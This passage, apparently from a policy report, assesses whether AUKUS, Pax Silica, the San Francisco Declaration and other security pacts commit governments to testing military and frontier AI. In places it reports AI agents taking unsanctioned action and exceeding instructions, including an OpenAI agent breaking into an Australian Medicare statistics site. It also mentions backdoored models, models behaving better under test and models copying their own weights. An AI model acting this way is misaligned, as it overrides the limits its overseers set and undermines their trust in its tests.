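The United States also began to build an organisation around the declaration. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that 54 states had endorsed its ten measures by March 2024, when officials held the first plenary and planned three working groups. The process stopped in 2025, after the change of administration, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) reports. The three AUKUS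 partners thus share principles that the United States, their sponsor, no longer promotes.

#### Australia

Australia still implements the declaration, together with the texts from two international summits on military AI, through its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The policy covers research, purchase, use and retirement of AI for the armed forces, and expressly includes frontier models. Systems must work reliably for well-defined uses and resist interference, and their designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

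The department also requires every AI system to have an identifiable "Accountable Officer", who documents and accepts the system's risks and limitations and passes this information on when someone else takes over. Controls include "robust Test and Evaluation" and reviews after incidents. For weapons, staff must seek legal advice early on whether the system needs a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check that new weapons are lawful.

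These duties are firm and would apply to Australian personnel in an AUKUS trial, but they do not extend to the other partners. The policy does not require Australia to share test results or incident reports with Britain or the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency, follows a separate framework.

#### Britain

The Ministry of Defence has its own rules in Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024). The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and contrasts it with the ministry's wider doctrine, which refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The assurance in the British announcement about Project Convergence closely follows the doctrine, so it looks like British policy applied to an AUKUS trial rather than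 wording that the three countries negotiated.

Britain has also continued to support international principles. At the military AI summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. Capacity reports that Britain was among them and that the United States and China were not. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit raised the question of whether middle powers would develop rules for military AI if the great powers lost interest. That question is awkward for Britain and Australia because they are developing much of their military AI with the United States.

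#### The United States

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, a weapon must also be shown to perform reliably and effectively under realistic conditions. This testing requirement predates the first AUKUS trial.

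The British and American standards can lead to different results. Suppose an armed undersea vehicle loses contact with its base for a day. An American commander might satisfy the directive by judging before launch where, when and against what the vehicle may act. Under the British doctrine, officials might decide that the circumstances also call for a person to be involved after launch. The partners would have to settle this before operating such a vehicle together, and they have not published an answer.

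Washington is revising its rules to speed up AI adoption. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy that permits "any lawful use" of AI. On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that replaced one from the Biden years. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

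CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026) reports that the memorandum nonetheless updates the rules on testing and risk management and keeps oversight tied to reliability and accountability. CSIS adds that it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what they do and take corrective action. The memorandum also gave the defence department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, followed by a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be current.

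Congress may limit how far the department can go. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law in June that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive already contains that phrase, but putting it in statute would prevent the department from removing it on its own.

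Britain and Australia have little say over American testing rules. If the United States relaxed those rules, they could refuse to use a particular American system, but they have no published AUKUS standard to cite against it.

### The UK–US partnership of September 2026

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new bilateral arrangement with the United States on 22 September 2026. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, describes it as "the launch of work" on an AI and Autonomy partnership. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office are to work together on "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The British government expects these to help protect critical national infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space", by detecting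 threats and deterring adversaries.

The government presents the partnership as building on AUKUS. In the same announcement, it reports that Britain and the United States had fired an American heavyweight torpedo the previous week from Excalibur, a 12-metre British undersea drone. Neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. The announcement does not attribute any part of the firing to AI or explain how a human authorised the shot.

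The description of the partnership names two responsible bodies and a purpose, but gives no timetable and no terms on testing, incident reporting or human control. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the government had not published a detailed timetable, a spending commitment or a list of projects. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) observes that Burnham added nothing on these points in the UN speech that evening. The AI Security Institute has no stated role, although it has a partnership with Dstl and could contribute through the Ministry of Defence.

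The word "trusted" permits safety work but doesn't require it. Business Quarter argues that AI for airspace or shipping lanes would need clear operating limits, resistance to manipulation and defined human oversight. Officials may well plan to provide all of these, but so far the only stated measure of progress is faster delivery of capabilities.

In the same speech, Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology. The two governments could cooperate on defence AI that day because the partnership did not require them to agree on rules for AI.

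### Adversarial testing, independent review and time to fielding

Two proposals from 2026 would change how the partners judge their own work. Mako, responding to the undersea project, observes that the three countries assure and certify software for autonomous systems differently, and that such methods are less developed at sea than in aviation. If the partners do not trust each other's certificates, each must repeat the others' tests or accept a system it has not checked. If they share classified sensor data unevenly, their systems may also behave differently in the same situation.

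Mako wants the Australian Defence Force to write an explicit doctrine on human control, including when a person must intervene, and to set up independent review of high-risk systems before they enter service. Red teams would test systems with poor communications, hostile interference and contacts that are hard to identify, to find failures that ordinary validation misses. For example, an undersea vehicle might lose its link to base near a seabed cable and then detect a vessel that could be a trawler or a spy ship. The testers would see whether it waited, withdrew or pressed on, and whether its operators could later work out why.

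Mako also recommends that the three partners agree on protocols for preventing escalation, with fast channels of communication after an incident, and that Canberra promote incident reporting for autonomous vessels in the region. Mako believes governments could report incidents without revealing sensitive capabilities. That may be optimistic, because even the time and place of a failure could show a rival where the vessels operate. Keeping reviews independent is also difficult, because a review body inside the defence force would have the necessary clearances but would belong to the organisation that wants the equipment.

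In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published on 3 December 2026 by ASPI, an Australian defence and security think tank, Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments do not by themselves deliver anything to military users. He proposes that the partners start with a shared operational problem and agree on what a solution must achieve. They would then check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could meet the requirement, and experiment only where these fell short. They would measure success by performance against the agreed requirements and by the time from agreeing on a need to first fielding a solution, not by the number of demonstrations.

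The performance measure would improve on the present record, in which announcements list activities but omit results. It could also accommodate most of what Mako wants. If the partners wrote a maximum rate of false identifications into the requirement, or a minimum chance that a stop command gets through under jamming, a system that failed on safety would also fail on performance. The time measure could weaken safety, because officials judged on time to fielding will be tempted to shorten a red-team exercise or leave hard safety targets out of the requirement. The effect on safety would therefore depend largely on who writes the requirements and whether someone other than the project's managers decides that a system has met them.

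### The five tests

| Text or activity | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS AI trials, 2023–26 | Yes, in TORVICE: electronic, laser and positioning attack | Joint trials and adoption of RAAIT | Yes, the working group and national laboratories | 2024, for adoption | Repeated trials, but no measured results |
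| AUKUS statements on responsible AI, 2023–24 | Only by implication | Human control, in the British text alone | No | No | No published test of human control |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, including degraded safety features | Yes, testing and monitoring by each state | Each state, with working groups from 2024 | No | Australia's policy; the joint process stopped in 2025 |
| Australia's defence AI policy, 2026 | Yes, bias, unintended harm and interference | Yes, testing, legal checks and incident reviews | Yes, Accountable Officers | No | No duty to share results with AUKUS partners |
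| UK–US partnership, September 2026 | Threats to infrastructure, not risks from AI | Faster delivery of capabilities | Yes, two defence bodies | None published | Too early |

The Pillar II partners have tested AI repeatedly but promised hardly anything in public about safety, whereas the governments in the UK–India and US–India pacts made promises about responsible AI and have shown few results. TORVICE comes closest to an AI safety commitment, because three governments jointly tested AI-enabled systems for a stated weakness. But the partners have not committed to repeating such tests, sharing every failure or keeping a system out of service until it passes.

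The undersea project's first deliveries are due in 2027, so the ministers could still make acceptance conditional on adversarial testing and a common certification standard.

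## Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica has been about AI from the start, whereas the UK–India, US–India and Quad agreements cover AI as one field among several. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it, which puts it under economic-security officials rather than defence ministries or national security advisers.

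Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank. India joined in February, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June.

### What members sign up to

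The founding declaration, reproduced in the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and places few demands on its members. They "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend", but never "agree" or "pledge", the verbs that count as commitments under the University of Toronto's coding manual. They want to depend less on a few suppliers, screen foreign investment more carefully and respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

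The declaration includes one phrase that could have led to safety work. The members recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but they do not define trustworthy or promise to check whether any system is. After that they use only "trusted", which they apply to vendors, partners and networks. They list frontier models as part of the supply chain, along with minerals refining and transport logistics. An official who thinks of a model as part of a supply chain will want to know who supplies it and whether the supply could stop. The declaration does not address what the model can do.

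The wording has changed at least once. The launch version printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* has a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, but the Lithuanian copy does not. The State Department may have removed the paragraph to make signing easier for other governments. It may have had the same reason for softening the US–India AI Opportunity Partnership for a wider group in June 2026.

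### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Most members of Pax Silica, including the EU, did not sign. At least four of the ten (the United States, the UK, Japan and India) had announced AI safety institutes, so the group had expertise in testing.

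The fullest account is Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI on the State Department's press release. It uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI, as the Quad's ministers did in October.

The signatories commit to protecting two kinds of asset. The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. The governments fear that hostile actors could steal or otherwise acquire it and gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage. A frontier model's weights would count as "software" or "knowledge", although the published accounts do not mention weights.

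The second is critical infrastructure: ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them. The governments are worried about disruption, hostile control and data leaks in these systems. For example, an attacker who shut down a shipping terminal that handles chip-making equipment could delay a factory on another continent.

The founding members had already said it was important to cooperate on enforcing such protections. The ten governments now have a common framework for deciding what to protect, and they call for stronger enforcement. The State Department described this as "a working partnership with a common baseline and a path to act on it".

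That path consists of five proposed working groups:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in important economic sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the "safe harbours" as secure industrial hubs, so they have nothing to do with AI safety.

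### What "AI security and resilience" covers

The rest of the declaration suggests that the fifth group's job doesn't include model testing of the kind Britain's AI Security Institute does, although the group's name could cover it. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists the signatories' concerns about technology as theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, and their concerns about infrastructure as sabotage, takeover and unauthorised access. IANS, ANI and Bureaucracy Times don't report any provision for testing models, sharing evaluations or reporting incidents.

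Misuse is a partial exception. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, summarises the aim as combating "unauthorised transfer or misuse of tech". But the misuse that the other accounts describe begins when a hostile actor obtains something it should not have. That description leaves out a fraudster who uses an ordinary paid chatbot subscription to write convincing scam messages.

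Five days earlier, governments had written in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects, and that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. The State Department justified the San Francisco Declaration in nearly the same way, saying that no country could secure the foundations of the new era by itself. However, it based this argument on the fragility of the models' supply chain rather than on the risks of the models.

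The fifth group might still find it hard to keep models out of its discussions. If its members share warnings about break-ins at ports and data centres, some of those warnings will be about AI agents like those in the British institute's disclosures of July 2026. An official protecting a port from such an agent would want to know what current models can do, how often they exceed their instructions and which safeguards stop them. Helberg said in June that Washington saw the dangers of its most advanced models in terms of infrastructure and cyber security. On that view, evaluations of a model's hacking ability would be well within the group's subject, but no government has proposed them.

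### Is supply-chain protection a safety measure?

Someone could object that protecting chips and weights is already AI safety work. The argument depends on how companies make a model safe for public use. They train it to refuse some requests, and they run safeguards on their own computers, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring for abuse, and the ability to close an account or withdraw the model.

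A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters, the monitoring or the risk of losing an account. The copy still refuses some requests, but the thief can remove many of these refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies, which costs far less than building the model did. The developer cannot repair the copy or switch it off.

Theft also undermines earlier evaluations. Suppose an institute finds that a model can plan a serious cyber-attack, but that the developer's filters block almost every attempt to make it do so. A stolen copy would still have that ability and could be run without the filters. Governments that relied on the filters when they accepted the model's release would then face a danger they had judged to be under control.

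Controls on chips help because someone who steals a large model needs processors to run it for many users or on many tasks at once. Protection against tampering matters too. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute calls for Pax Silica to include stronger guarantees that adversaries cannot access or interfere with American technology. Its argument is about national and economic security, but it also applies to safety, because an intruder who altered a model's training data could make the model behave normally in tests and dangerously when it received a particular signal.

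The counterargument is that none of this shows how a model behaves when its owner runs it. The agents in the British institute's July disclosures took unsanctioned action without being stolen. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that gives a customer dangerous medical advice.

The argument from theft also fails for models with published weights, because anyone can download them. Once the weights are public, a model's safety depends on which problems the developer found and fixed before release. Pax Silica's members support such models. In the AI Opportunity statement of June 2026, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 35 governments said they intended to advance "trusted AI models", both open and closed-source.

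Good security can partly contain a misbehaving model. Limiting what can leave a data centre makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere, or for an agent to reach systems outside its task. But engineers must design for this by treating the model itself as a possible threat, and the signatories' stated worry is hostile outsiders.

Protection against theft is a safety measure for powerful closed models, but it cannot replace evaluation. It partly depends on evaluation, because the strictest security is expensive and slows researchers down, and a government can't judge which models need it without knowing what they can do.

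### What "pro-innovation" would ask of members

The first working group could affect AI safety more directly than the fifth. Helberg has said that Pax Silica would promote a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach to AI policy". According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he summed this up as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and said the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" that apply outside the countries that write them.

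MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the June statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The governments' promise was milder, and they do not say that strict rules are incompatible with innovation or investment. The EU could sign Pax Silica's founding declaration without repealing any of its binding AI law.

Members with safety institutes have even less reason to change anything, because institutes that rely on companies' cooperation impose no rules. Compulsory rules are more likely to cause conflict. If a member required every developer to pass an outside test before releasing a powerful model, American companies would have to comply to sell there, and the US government might well call the rule burdensome.

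The United States could not use the declaration to force that member to back down, but the member might hesitate anyway. Pax Silica offers its partners access to American technology, and a government waiting for processors has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the supplier. Such pressure would be hard to detect from outside because its main effect would be to keep governments from proposing laws.

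The group could also make testing easier by extending the compatible assurance methods that techUK proposed for Britain and India to more countries. A company that sells a medical chatbot in Britain, India and Japan could then prove its safety once instead of three times. This framework would be pro-innovation in the ordinary sense, and the group would have to discuss what counts as an adequate safety test.

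### Reactions and spending

Members have mostly welcomed Pax Silica for economic reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists the benefits as more resilient supply chains, better coordination with partners and new opportunities for European business. The Commission also expected the partnership to contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Mohanty wrote in March 2026 that many people in India first took Pax Silica for a semiconductor agreement, and that some saw it as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply. Mohanty points out that the State Department had always said it was more about AI than chips.

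China's reaction was hostile, although the San Francisco Declaration does not name China. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the ten governments of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. There was also opposition in the Philippines, where the coalition plans a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported mass demonstrations against it around the time of the signing.

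Bean, who works on technology policy at ORF America, was more sympathetic in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean acknowledged the criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considered it the best-placed group of its kind to sustain American leadership in technology, but found "few tangible outcomes to date". The outcomes Bean wanted to see by the first anniversary in December 2026 were investments, minerals contracts, construction or money from Congress, and did not include safety testing.

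The funding is uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to work with Congress to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish that the department had spent any of it. In August the department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking sensitive cargo that would start in Panama. Up to $50 million was available, but the official listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

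The cargo project would itself be an AI system, combining customs declarations, shipping records and other commercial data to estimate which shipments were risky and speed qualifying cargo through. Bureaucracy Times asks how accurate the AI would be, how companies could get errors corrected and what would happen to firms that failed to qualify as trusted shippers. Testers could measure its accuracy with ordinary methods, such as counting how often it flagged legitimate cargo or missed smuggled chips. The department told applicants to address technical standards and conflicts of interest, but it had not settled all the safeguards.

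### The five tests

| Text | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding declaration, December 2025 | Dependence and unfair trade, but not AI behaviour | Economic cooperation, none on testing | No | No | Nothing on safety to deliver |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | No | Support for pro-innovation policies | No | No | Nothing on safety to deliver |
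| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes: theft, hostile acquisition and sabotage | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure | Five proposed working groups | None reported | Too early |

The San Francisco Declaration arguably contains an AI safety commitment, because the signatories promise to limit a stated risk, and the theft of a powerful model would be dangerous. The case is weak because nobody has yet confirmed that "sensitive technologies" include model weights or said what each government must do to protect them. The working groups were only proposals when the ten governments signed in mid-November 2026, and they have no record to judge.

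## Pacts in which the United States takes no part

American preferences could explain why iCET, the Quad, AUKUS and Pax Silica omit AI safety commitments, but not why the TSI, which Britain and India made without Washington, is weak on AI safety. Comparing the TSI with four other partnerships shows whether it is typical: Britain's separate partnerships with Japan and South Korea, Japan's with India, and one between Australia, Canada and India. These four fit the definition of a security-led pact less closely than the TSI does. Heads of government announced all of them, usually as part of a wider package on defence, trade and supply chains.

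### Britain's accords with Japan and South Korea

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida agreed the Hiroshima Accord on 18 May 2023 (UK government, *The Hiroshima Accord*, 2023). The accord, which they called a "political document", begins with defence, including larger joint exercises and a shared combat aircraft programme. AI appears in the part on prosperity and economic security, under the two countries' existing Digital Partnership.

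In *The Hiroshima Accord*, the leaders of the United Kingdom and Japan promised "further discussions on AI", focusing on "human-centric and trustworthy AI" and on making their governance frameworks compatible. They also planned to work closely on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The subject was well chosen, six months before the Bletchley summit, but the leaders promised only to talk and work closely. By contrast, they set a year-end deadline for a memorandum on critical minerals.

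A follow-up agreement three years later was more specific. On 14 June 2026, Keir Starmer and Sanae Takaichi signed the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*. They promised closer cooperation between the British and Japanese AI safety institutes on "the science of AI evaluation", through the institutes' international network, and a high-level dialogue on AI between the two governments. The leaders presented the accompanying *Joint Declaration on Economic Security Cooperation*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as a complement to the Hiroshima Accord. The agreements had begun with defence and economic security and now also covered the institutes.

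The science of evaluation is research into how to test AI models. For example, two laboratories might give the same model the same tasks and investigate why their scores differ, or check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Such work makes later evaluations more reliable. Agreeing to do it doesn't oblige either institute to examine a particular model or share its results with the other, and the partnership sets no budget or deadline for it. The leaders don't report any earlier joint test by the two institutes.

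Britain's agreement with South Korea mentions AI safety by name. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol signed *The Downing Street Accord* (UK government, 2023) in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. It too is a political document with a large defence component, including a new joint meeting of foreign and defence ministers and patrols to enforce sanctions on North Korea. The leaders intended to keep discussing AI norms and technical standards, "including advancing AI safety". They pledged to collaborate more closely on the responsible military use of AI, which they said should always comply with international humanitarian law. They would also "endeavour to collaborate" on international AI governance, partly by co-hosting a "mini, virtual" AI safety summit.

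The two governments delivered more than they had promised with the weak verb "endeavour". They hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the UK government reported that ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on AI safety science. The companies made their promises to set thresholds for unacceptable danger at the same summit.

The accord was only partly responsible for the summit. The two countries were already preparing to host it when the UK government announced the accompanying science agreements, so the leaders were probably recording an existing plan. The announcement also included up to £4.5 million for general research links between Britain and Korea, with no stated share for AI safety.

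### Japan and India: from joint research to risk-testing

Japan and India wrote little about AI safety in August 2025 and considerably more eleven months later. The earlier texts include the *Joint Declaration on Security Cooperation between Japan and India* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which the governments adopted in Tokyo on 29 August. It provides for an annual dialogue between the two national security advisers. AI appears once, in a list with robotics, quantum technology and other fields in which the governments want joint research "while ensuring security and integrity". Elsewhere they agree to share assessments of emerging security risks and to explore working together on defence against chemical and biological threats. AI evaluators study both subjects, but the governments did not connect either with AI.

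They also launched the Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative that month. In a text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative appears among measures on supply chains and strategic trade, and its stated aim is an "innovative and trusted AI ecosystem". The ministry's overview, *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative*, lists four areas: joint development of AI solutions, institutions and governance, training, and infrastructure. One project is a data-sharing platform for urban transport in Delhi and elsewhere.

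Indian and Japanese officials held the first AI Strategic Dialogue under the initiative in Mumbai on 21 April 2026 (ThePrint, *First India-Japan AI Strategic Dialogue held*, 2026). *India, Japan launch inaugural AI dialogue to shape next decade* (LatestLY) names the co-chairs as Amit Shukla, who is responsible for cyber diplomacy at India's foreign ministry, and Takahiro Hanada, a cyber-security official at Japan's. Diplomats who specialise in security were therefore in charge of AI policy between the two countries, rather than the national security advisers or the technology ministries.

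On 2 July 2026 the two governments issued a pair of agreements that went much further. In the *Japan-India Joint Declaration on Economic Security Cooperation*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they promise to "collaborate on model evaluation, benchmarking and risk-testing" and to put shared safety tools and good practice into operation. The foreign ministries are to lead this work through the AI dialogue and a separate dialogue on economic security.

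India's pacts with the United States and Britain contain no promise to test AI models as direct as this one. Its placement is odd, because the governments list it among the ways to promote safe AI "by fostering diversified, resilient, and trusted supply chains", and testing a model does not diversify its suppliers. The drafters seem to have fitted safety work into a document about something else. This could help the safety work survive, since economic security is a priority for both governments, or it could lead officials to give testing less attention than chips and minerals whenever they meet.

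The second agreement, the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, also from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes a weaker commitment on testing. The prime ministers "emphasized the need" for more cooperation on evaluating models and assessing their capabilities, and encouraged "relevant institutions" to explore this through the Trusted AI Commons from the New Delhi summit. They didn't name the institutions, although each country had an AI safety institute. They were more specific about workers, repeating a goal of bringing 500 highly skilled Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030.

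The prime ministers did recognise, however, that frontier models have advanced cyber abilities, which help defenders but can also be misused. They decided to cooperate more on AI-enabled cybersecurity and on the security of AI systems. They also welcomed several memorandums on building AI. In one, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, the Indian developer BharatGen and Japan's National Institute of Informatics agreed to do joint research on large language models. As the leaders describe it, this memorandum is about development, although engineers who build models for Indian languages and Japanese would be well placed to write safety tests in those languages.

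There is no public sign that Japan and India had run a joint evaluation by early December 2026, only five months after they promised to.

### Australia, Canada and India

The prime ministers of Australia, Canada and India announced the Australia–Canada–India Technology and Innovation Partnership (ACITI) at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The founding statement, which the Prime Minister of Australia published as *Agreement among the government of Australia, the government of Canada*, is a few short paragraphs long and mostly covers clean energy and supply chains. The three countries said they would look at the "development and mass adoption" of AI for the benefit of their citizens. They did not mention risk, safety or trust.

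The following month, The Strategist's *Australia, Canada and India team up for technology future* (2025) warned that without careful coordination ACITI could become "another partnership that under-delivers". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Operationalizing the Australia–Canada–India Technology and Innovation Partnership* described ACITI as part of a wider effort by countries in the region to reduce strategic vulnerabilities and have more say over technology.

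The three prime ministers agreed in March 2026 to take the partnership forward, according to *Australia, Canada and India strengthen ties*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. That department then signed a memorandum with Canada's Department of Industry and India's IT ministry. Its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding* (2026), published on 10 July, lists four subjects for AI cooperation: adoption and skills, start-ups and investment, exchanges on policy and regulation, and "AI risks and mitigations".

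That phrase improves on the founding statement, but the overview doesn't specify a risk or a mitigation. A joint working group is to choose priorities and decide how to carry them out. There is no public sign yet of a joint test, a research fund for AI safety or an incident procedure under ACITI.

Three civilian ministries run the ACITI partnership, so security officials are not to blame for its vagueness. The Australian and Canadian ministries already had experience with safety work, having signed the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) on behalf of their institutes in March. Australia signed a similar memorandum with Britain in May, and Khan (2026), in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*, reported one between the Canadian and Korean institutes in July. These governments evidently prefer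 to arrange testing in separate agreements. ACITI is therefore poor evidence of how much Australia and Canada cooperate on safety. It is better evidence of how much India cooperates with them, since India has no such separate agreement with either country on the public record.

### More than Washington's pacts promise, but only recently

In 2023, governments promised much the same things whether or not the United States took part. Sunak and Kishida's promise of discussions on trustworthy AI was no firmer than the benchmarks India and the United States had proposed that January, and arguably less useful. The Downing Street Accord went further by including a safety summit, but American officials did not object to such summits at the time, and the United States signed the Seoul Declaration.

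By the summer of 2026, India and Japan had agreed to different things with the United States than with other partners. India signed the "paralysis of fear" statement with the United States in February and promised risk-testing with Japan in July. Japan had joined the Pax Silica declaration, which contains nothing on testing, but promised work on evaluation with both Britain and India. The choice of partner is probably part of the reason for these differences. But the United States cannot be the whole reason, because Britain and India also left testing out of their joint AI centre in October 2025, and Japan and India left it out of their texts in August 2025.

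Events may have mattered as much. Japan co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so the February 2026 summit gave Japan and India something to build on. By July, the two prime ministers were worried enough about models' hacking abilities to write about them.

### Testing models that belong to someone else

Governments that agree to evaluate frontier models need access to them, and few of these countries have their own. *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, reports that the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. American companies developed every model at the true frontier, and the two countries hosted about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The centre does not consider China a realistic supplier for Australia.

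An evaluator with an ordinary subscription can test only the public version of a model. If it refuses to explain how to break into a water company's network, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could plan the attack without them. To find out, the evaluator usually needs the developer to provide a version with fewer safeguards, and testing a model before release requires early access. Japan can't get either kind of access from India, nor can Australia get it from Canada, however much they trust each other.

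In their AI statement, the Japanese and Indian leaders said that arrangements for "evaluation, controlled release and trusted access" should be based on risk and "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". If a developer gives only American companies and agencies a model that is good at finding software flaws, a bank in Mumbai or a power company in Osaka has to defend itself without it. Neither government controls these arrangements, so the leaders were in effect asking companies and officials elsewhere, above all in the United States, not to leave their countries out. India had sought a similar assurance from Washington a few weeks earlier.

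Britain has less of a problem because its institute already has access to many models before release. That makes it a valuable partner for Japan, although the developers' terms may prevent it from sharing what it learns. Both institutes rely on foreign developers for now, but they could one day test models from British and Japanese companies if Starmer and Takaichi succeed in making their countries "AI makers and not just AI takers".

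Governments can still do useful work with models already on the market. *AI safety science*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes several joint exercises in which Australia has taken part through the institutes' network. The exercises covered methods for testing foundation models, performance in different languages, and the risk that AI agents leak data, commit fraud or cause cyber incidents. Australia also has memorandums with frontier laboratories on safety and security, which could give it the access that no ally can provide. Its AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems by July 2026, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

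Dependence on a few AI companies may also discourage a government from making demands of them. The United States Studies Centre wants Australia's AI strategy to focus on keeping access to frontier AI on good terms. A minister who follows that advice has a reason to avoid annoying the few companies that can provide that access. Australia's government nevertheless decided in November 2026 to impose rules on those companies.

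### Australia's mandatory safeguards

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government about the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long to do so, and it apologised for the breach and its slow response.

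On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a regulator to enforce them. The rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, as the Associated Press reported in The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The rules would carry financial penalties, which the government had not set.

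Australia's plan includes independent checks of frontier models, according to the Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes these as third-party evaluations and says developers would also have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that Albanese had already promised AI standards in July, with a bill expected in early 2027, and warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies".

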